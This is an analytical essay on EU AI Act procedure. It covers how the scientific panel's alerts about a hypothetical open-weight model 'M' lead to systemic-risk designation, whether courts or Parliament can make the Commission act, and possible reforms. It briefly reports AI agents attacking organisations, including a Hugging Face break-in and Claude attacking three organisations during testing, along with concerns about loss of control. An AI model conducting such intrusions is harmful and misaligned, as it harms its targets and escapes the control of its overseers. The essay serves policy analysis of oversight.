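The Commission must protect trade secrets at every stage, including when it publishes the list of models with systemic risk. This matters less for M than for a closed model, since anyone can examine M's weights. But the provider may still want to keep the make-up of its training data, the names of its customers and how much it spent confidential.

In cases that can lead to fines, the Commission warns a company if it disagrees with the company's claim that information is secret. The company then has a week to object. If it does, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least a week later, which leaves just enough time to ask a court to stop the disclosure. Designation has no such steps, so a provider worried about what might appear in a published decision would be wise to mark its secrets when it replies to the first request for information.

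### Whether a provider can challenge the alert

A provider almost certainly can't ask a court to annul an alert. Article 263 covers acts with binding legal effects, and the EU courts require that the act change the applicant's legal position. An alert obliges the AI Office to respond within two weeks, but it imposes nothing on the provider. The iMessage ruling against Apple is consistent with this, since a company gains no new duties when the Commission decides not to designate it.

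The provider would have to wait for the designation and raise any defects in the alert then. If only 29 of the panel's 60 members had voted for the alert about M, the provider could show that the panel had never validly adopted it. But the Commission can designate M on its own initiative, so the court would probably ask whether the evidence supported the decision, regardless of how the Commission obtained that evidence. The defect would matter more if the Commission had relied on the panel's authority without checking its work.

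A leaked alert could do damage that annulment wouldn't repair, for example if hospitals cancelled their contracts with M's provider. The provider might then sue the EU for compensation, a claim that doesn't require a binding act. It would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, a loss, and a direct link between them. An honest warning that turned out to be wrong probably wouldn't be a serious breach, but a member who gave a confidential draft to a journalist might have committed one.

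### Thin safeguards and the need for speed

Providers can fairly complain that designation changes their duties more than most fines would, yet comes with fewer safeguards. The vague standard makes this worse. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" instead of resolving the uncertainty. A company can't prepare much of a defence in ten working days if it doesn't know how close to the frontier a model must be to qualify for designation.

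The argument for deciding quickly is that a slow decision may be useless. Courthouse News reports a similar exchange at the TikTok hearing, where ByteDance's lawyers warned that the Commission was applying numerical presumptions so aggressively that it caught challengers as well as entrenched companies. The Commission answered that the law was meant to let it act before a platform became untouchable. The time pressure is greater with AI models because they fall behind the frontier within months. The duties that follow designation are also lighter than a ban, and the Commission can lift them later.

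But most of the delay before designation comes from steps other than the hearing. In M's case, the provider's comments take 21 of the 92 days between the complete alert and the decision, so cutting that period to two weeks would save only a week. Full access to the file could take longer, since lawyers can argue for months about what to redact, but even in cases involving fines the Commission can avoid that by handing over redacted documents.

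Court review can't make up for a poor hearing either. Even if the case moved as fast as ByteDance's, M would be well over a year behind by the time of the judgment, and if it moved as slowly as Meta's, hardly anyone would still be using M. The comments in May 2027 are therefore the provider's only real chance to change the outcome while it matters. The Commission could strengthen that stage without new legislation by publishing a short procedure that gives providers 21 days to comment, the panel's test results and a way to check user figures from hosts. Each designation would take about a week longer, but the Commission would have fewer procedural errors to defend in court.

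## Whether an alert can make the Commission act

The European Commission's text of Article 90 says the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after an alert. The AI Office has two weeks to either launch a measure or close the alert, and nothing in the Act limits its reasons for closing one. The panel could therefore find a dangerous model, follow the full procedure and still see the Office do nothing. The alert's force would then depend on who can make the Commission reconsider, or at least make its refusal embarrassing.

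### No duty to explain a closure

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454 requires the AI Office to give reasons for two kinds of refusal, but not for closing an alert:

| What the AI Office turns down | Must it give reasons? | Must it tell the AI Board? |
|---|---|---|
| A national authority's request for the panel's help | Yes, Article 14(5) | No |
| The panel's request for a provider's documents | Yes, Article 16(3) | Yes, in regular reports |
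| A qualified alert | No | No |

The drafters probably didn't intend this difference. The paragraph on processing alerts is almost identical to the one on requests for documents, and refers to an alert as a "request". It looks as if they copied the deadline and left out the sentence on reasons. They may also have seen an alert as a tip that an authority can file without replying, whereas a national authority that asks for help is waiting for an answer.

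The EU treaties might require the Commission to give reasons when it closes an alert. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires legal acts to state reasons, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. A government could argue that closing an alert is a decision and therefore requires reasons. The Commission would answer that closure is an internal administrative step that changes nobody's legal position. The EU courts don't appear to have ruled on this.

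In practice the panel would probably hear something informally, because AI Office staff help run its Secretariat and meet its members. But Parliament or a court would have nothing to examine if the Office had only mentioned in conversation that it was too busy to look at Model M.

### Suing the Commission for failing to act

Article 265 TFEU lets the EU courts declare that an institution has unlawfully failed to act. The applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution hasn't "defined its position" within two months, the applicant has another two months to sue. The court can't make the missing decision itself, but the institution has to comply with the judgment.

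A failure to act is unlawful only if the institution had a duty to act. In a case brought in 1968, an Advocate General wrote that "a mere possibility within the framework of a discretion" wasn't enough, as quoted in a later opinion on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. The best-known example is *Star Fruit v Commission* (case 247/87). A Belgian banana trader complained that France's banana rules broke EU law, and asked the Court of Justice to declare that the Commission should have started proceedings against France. The Court rejected the action in 1989 because the Commission could choose whether to start proceedings, so private parties had no right to make it take a particular position.

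A company can't get around this by asking a court to annul the refusal. *Case T-126/95* (BAILII, 1995), a judgment of what is now the General Court, rules out both kinds of action when the Commission declines to bring proceedings against a member state.

The "may" in Article 90 seems to give the Commission the same kind of discretion. If the AI Office closed the alert about M because it had more urgent work, a court would probably hold that the legislators had left that choice to the Commission.

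Competition law is a closer comparison than *Star Fruit*, which concerned proceedings against a member state. Such proceedings are politically delicate, and the Commission has unusually wide discretion over them. In competition law, as under the AI Act, the Commission investigates companies. It can reject a competition complaint because other cases matter more, but the EU courts require it to examine the complaint carefully and explain the rejection, which the complainant can then challenge. The panel's members don't have a complainant's rights, but Article 19 of the Implementing Regulation provides that the Office "shall evaluate" an alert, so a court could at least object if the Office closed one without reading it.

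The result can be different when the duty is clear, as in *Sweden v Commission* (case T-521/14). A 2012 law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insecticides, required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it needed to finish an impact assessment first. Sweden sued in July 2014. The General Court ruled in December 2015 that the duty was clear, precise and unconditional, and that the impact assessment did not justify the delay. Even then, the Commission didn't adopt the criteria for biocides until September 2017.

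The two-week limit is the closest thing to that duty in the alert procedure. Suppose the panel completed its alert about M on 1 March 2027 and the Office never answered. A government could send a formal letter on 15 March and sue on 15 May. If the case took as long as Sweden's, judgment would come in late October 2028, when M would be almost two years behind the best closed model.

The Commission could also end the case at any time by closing the alert, because that would define its position. Under the Court of First Instance's *Ladbroke Racing Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the court need not rule once the institution has ended its failure to act. The panel could therefore use Article 265 to get an answer, but the Commission could still refuse to designate the model.

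A better Article 265 case would challenge the Commission's failure to publish the list of models with systemic risk. The Commission must publish this list, but the Act sets no date, so a court would have to decide whether 16 months is too long.

### Who could sue

Member states and the EU institutions can bring an Article 265 case without showing that they have anything at stake. The scientific panel isn't an institution and has no legal personality, so it can't sue.

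Individuals and companies can complain only about an act that the institution should have addressed to them. The courts have extended this to acts that would concern them directly and individually. The Commission would address M's designation to M's provider, which doesn't want it. A hospital whose billing program M can break into would have to show that the missing decision affects it differently from everyone else, which is roughly the "Plaumann test" that Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases* mentions. The hospital would almost certainly fail, because hospitals in nine countries use the same program.

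A hospital could instead sue the EU for compensation after an attack. But the EU is liable for an omission only if it had a legal duty to act, so the claimant would again face the obstacle that the Commission "may" designate a model. The alert would at least prove that the Commission knew about the danger.

The remaining possible plaintiffs are the 27 governments and the other EU institutions, and the European Parliament is the most likely of them to sue. In 1983 it sued the Council for failing to adopt a common transport policy. It won where the treaty set a definite obligation and lost on the general complaint that there was no policy. In October 2021 it sued the Commission for not using a new power to withhold EU money from countries that undermine the rule of law. The Commission started the procedure against Hungary in April 2022, and Parliament dropped the case. The lawsuit may have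 helped, but the Commission had said all along that it was waiting for a ruling on whether the law was valid, and that ruling came in February 2022.

A lawsuit can therefore put political pressure on the Commission even if nobody expects a judgment. For that to work with alerts, Parliament would have to know that the panel had sent one.

### Pressure outside the courts

The AI Board is well placed to press the Commission because each of its members represents a government that could sue it. But the rules require the AI Office to inform the Board only when the Office acts on an alert, so the Board might never learn of an alert that the Office closes without acting.

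The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, can speak to the Board in person. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), he did so on 18 November about how the two bodies could work together, at a meeting that also covered recent AI incidents. He could presumably tell the Board that the Office had closed an alert, though confidentiality might prevent him from naming the model. The Board could then ask the Office to explain, but it couldn't reopen the alert.

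Parliament can put written questions to the Commission, hold hearings and influence the AI Office's budget. It can also dismiss the whole Commission, but it would not do so over one AI model. Written questions do produce information. After reports about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament (MEP), asked how many officials worked on advanced models. The answer was that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An MEP could also ask how many alerts the Office has received and closed, and the Commission would struggle to argue that those numbers are trade secrets.

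The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by the EU institutions. Any EU citizen or resident can complain, so a panel member could do so without the support of 30 colleagues. Unlike a court, the Ombudsman doesn't require the complainant to be individually concerned. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files and could well criticise it for closing a serious alert without explanation. The Commission then has three months to respond, but it doesn't have to follow a recommendation. This route suits a complaint that the Commission gave no reasons much better than a complaint that it didn't designate a model, because the Ombudsman would hesitate to second-guess a technical judgement.

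Publicity may be the panel's strongest means of getting the Commission to act, since a newspaper report that 31 independent experts had warned about a model, and that the Commission had done nothing, would be hard to ignore. But the panel's confidentiality rules make it risky for a member to prompt such a report. The UN's equivalent body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is freer to speak publicly. On 21 September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a public brief on the incident. The UN panel's 40 experts concluded that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. Unlike the UN panel, the EU panel can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't appear to have published any assessment of a model or an incident. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs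 the UN panel and also sits on the EU one.

### What the panel has done so far

No alert has become public as of 6 December 2026, and neither the Commission's web page on the panel nor its reports of the panel's meetings mention one. The panel may have sent one confidentially, but that seems unlikely because the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work in November, according to the Commission's account of that month's meeting.

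The panel was about seven weeks into its term when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The panel had no power to send an alert until 2 August, and the dispute over whether the Act covers testing would have complicated an alert sent after that date.

The Commission reacted publicly before the panel did. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a report on a German AI news site.

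The panel held a special meeting with Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the Commission's page on the panel, they discussed loss of control of models, how easily people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. The AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic that month because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. The Commission says the panel contributed some of the questions.

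On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office briefed it on enforcement, and members discussed five areas of work: evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and other social risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The Office also invited members to propose topics "for discussion with the AI Office".

Stanciuc says the formal investigations that the Commission is reportedly preparing could slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

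### Influence without alerts, or an idle power

On a favourable reading of this record, the panel has had influence without needing an alert. The most likely first result of an alert is a request for information, and the panel helped to write one within weeks of meeting Virkkunen, without needing 31 votes or a file of evidence. The Commission would also have learned nothing new from an alert, since Hugging Face had already been in the news worldwide. On this view, the formal power matters mainly because it gives the AI Office a reason to listen to the panel.

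The comparison also shows why that reading is weak. Employers listen to unions because strikes cost them money. If the AI Office can close an alert in two weeks, in private and without giving reasons, an alert puts almost no pressure on it, and the threat of one shouldn't worry it much. The panel's leverage comes instead from the risk that a refusal would leak, or that respected members would resign over it.

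On a less favourable reading, the power to issue alerts is going unused. The Commission planned to rely on alerts until August 2026, but this produced no known alerts, since the panel did not exist for most of that time. Once the panel began work, it helped with inquiries the Commission had already decided to make. Neither the special meeting nor the questions to the two companies show what would happen if the panel wanted an investigation and the Commission didn't.

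The power has existed for only four months, so it is too early to call it a failure. Most members have other jobs, and the panel seems to lack the rules of procedure it would want before a contested vote. But the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries are poor evidence for the favourable reading, because they concern two of the most closely watched companies in the world. Alerts matter most for a model like M, whose developer regulators in Brussels are not already watching. The panel's first alert about such a model, and the Office's reply, would be far more informative than another joint questionnaire.

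### Staff and political will

Virkkunen holds that the EU has the rules it needs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in the autumn she praised the AI Act as a strong basis for dealing with the dangers of AI agents, while also calling for an international agreement. She said in Dublin in October that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Soares reports that a Commission spokesperson told reporters in September that the EU already had "everything in place". The EU argues that the Act forces companies to assess and mitigate risks under threat of massive fines or bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

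Most of her critics don't dispute that the powers exist. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving technology. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office could already restrict or recall dangerous models, but that the Commission had to give it the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

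In November several campaign groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to the European Council, made up of the heads of the EU's governments. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. None of the main demands in Uuk's summary concerns the scientific panel, although its members are qualified to verify such claims.

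The Commission's own chief scientific advisers and ethics group have made a similar case. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's paper *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November, they called for effective enforcement of the Act and for Europe to become better at evaluating AI independently of the companies that develop it.

The staffing figures support the critics. The New York Times found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk's October newsletter. Soares cites an Agence Europe report that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. The safety unit has about 40 people, little more than one per provider, before counting the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries. Most of them have a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, so the problem is mainly the unit's size.

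A shortage of staff gives the Office a genuine reason to close alerts. If investigating an alert took four people three months, ten alerts a year would occupy a quarter of the unit. But a good alert also saves the Office work, because the panel has already found the model, run the tests and written up the results. Two engineers might be able to repeat the hospital tests on M in a week, since anyone can download its weights. The panel should therefore expect the Office to be more receptive to an alert that comes with working code than to one that asks it to investigate a suspicion.

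More staff wouldn't solve everything. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office enforces the Act using definitions that companies partly write themselves, including what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of these choices so that outsiders can compare them. She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading labs. These teams would see evidence about closed models that the panel can't get, but they wouldn't help with M if its developer was too small to be given a team.

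### "Act or explain"

EU financial law contains a stronger version of the same idea. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), in which central bankers and supervisors look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It can't order anybody to do anything, but it can send recommendations to governments, supervisors and, on matters of EU legislation, the Commission. Under a rule known as "act or explain", the recipient must report what it has done in response or justify doing nothing.

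| | ESRB recommendation | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Majority needed | Two-thirds of the votes cast | More than half of all members |
| Recipient must act | No | No |
| Recipient must justify inaction | Yes | No |
| Who judges the justification | The ESRB | Nobody |
| What follows a poor justification | The ESRB informs the Council and Parliament | Nothing |
| Publication | The ESRB can decide to publish | No clear rule |

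The recipient still makes the final decision, but a weak excuse would hurt it politically, because it has to give its reasons in writing to a body that understands the subject and can complain to Parliament about them. If the ESRB has published the recommendation, Parliament can also invite the ESRB's chair to discuss the matter.

In December 2012 the ESRB recommended that the Commission require money market funds to stop promising a fixed share price. These funds hold short-term debt, and investors treat them almost like bank accounts. The Commission had to respond to the recommendation, but its 2013 proposal let funds keep the fixed price if they held a reserve of 3% of their assets. The final law of 2017 kept fixed prices for some types of fund.

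The comparison has limits. The ESRB attaches this duty to its recommendations, not to its warnings, and an alert is closer to a warning because the panel doesn't have to propose a remedy. The ESRB's voting members also include the heads of the national central banks, who are harder to ignore than 60 academics and researchers working part-time. And the ESRB mostly addresses whole sectors or countries, so it has less reason to worry about seriously harming one company by mistake.

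None of this explains why the AI Office shouldn't have to give reasons. The legislators accepted that principle in the Digital Omnibus, which entitles national authorities to a reasoned answer within four months when they ask the Office to look into an AI system. A single national authority now has a stronger claim to a reply than a majority of the EU's scientific experts.

### Possible changes

Requiring the Office to give reasons when it closes an alert would be the easiest reform. The Commission could do this by amending its own Implementing Regulation, copying the sentence it already uses for refused requests. The Office would need a few days to write each explanation, and the majority rule should keep the number of alerts small. The legal drawback is that if the Commission later designated M, its provider would quote any doubts the Office had expressed about the hospital tests. The Office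 could limit this by stating whether it had rejected the evidence or only given priority to other work. It would be awkward for the Office to admit that it had put other work first, which is a good argument for requiring it to disclose this.

The Office could also send the AI Board its reasons for closing an alert, as it already does for the panel's requests for documents. Governments would then know about the closure while they still had time to object.

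Publication is harder because it can hurt innocent companies and help attackers. A yearly count of alerts received, acted on and closed would avoid both problems. But if the first count was zero, the panel would look idle, and its members might feel pressure to send a weak alert. A summary of each alert, published once the provider had fixed the problem or after a year at the latest, would tell the public more. For open-weight models, the summary might have to leave out the dangerous capability, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

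A deadline for deciding on designation would do the most to make Article 265 useful, because the Commission would then have a clear duty to act by a set date, as it did in Sweden's case. Four months, the limit for national authorities' requests, would have been enough for M, whose designation took 92 days from the complete alert. That would be tight for a closed model that the Office had to evaluate, so the Commission should be able to extend the deadline once if it gives reasons. The risk is that an overworked Office would refuse doubtful cases that it might otherwise have kept investigating. Legislators would probably have to put the deadline in the Act itself, since the Implementing Regulation covers the panel's alerts but not the Commission's designation decisions.

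Requiring the Commission to designate a model whenever the panel sends an alert would go too far. Members vote on a suspicion, mostly without access to the provider's records, and they don't answer to voters or to Parliament. If their vote had legal consequences for a provider, the provider would be entitled to a hearing before the panel, and members would need legal support and probably a salary. The procedure would become slower, and members might hesitate to send an alert they weren't sure about.

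The simpler changes don't require new legislation. The Office could voluntarily explain why it closes alerts, starting with the first one it receives. The panel could propose a rule on giving reasons when it adopts its rules of procedure, though the Secretariat would have to agree. The natural time to consider changes that require amending the Act is 2028, since the Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and resources.
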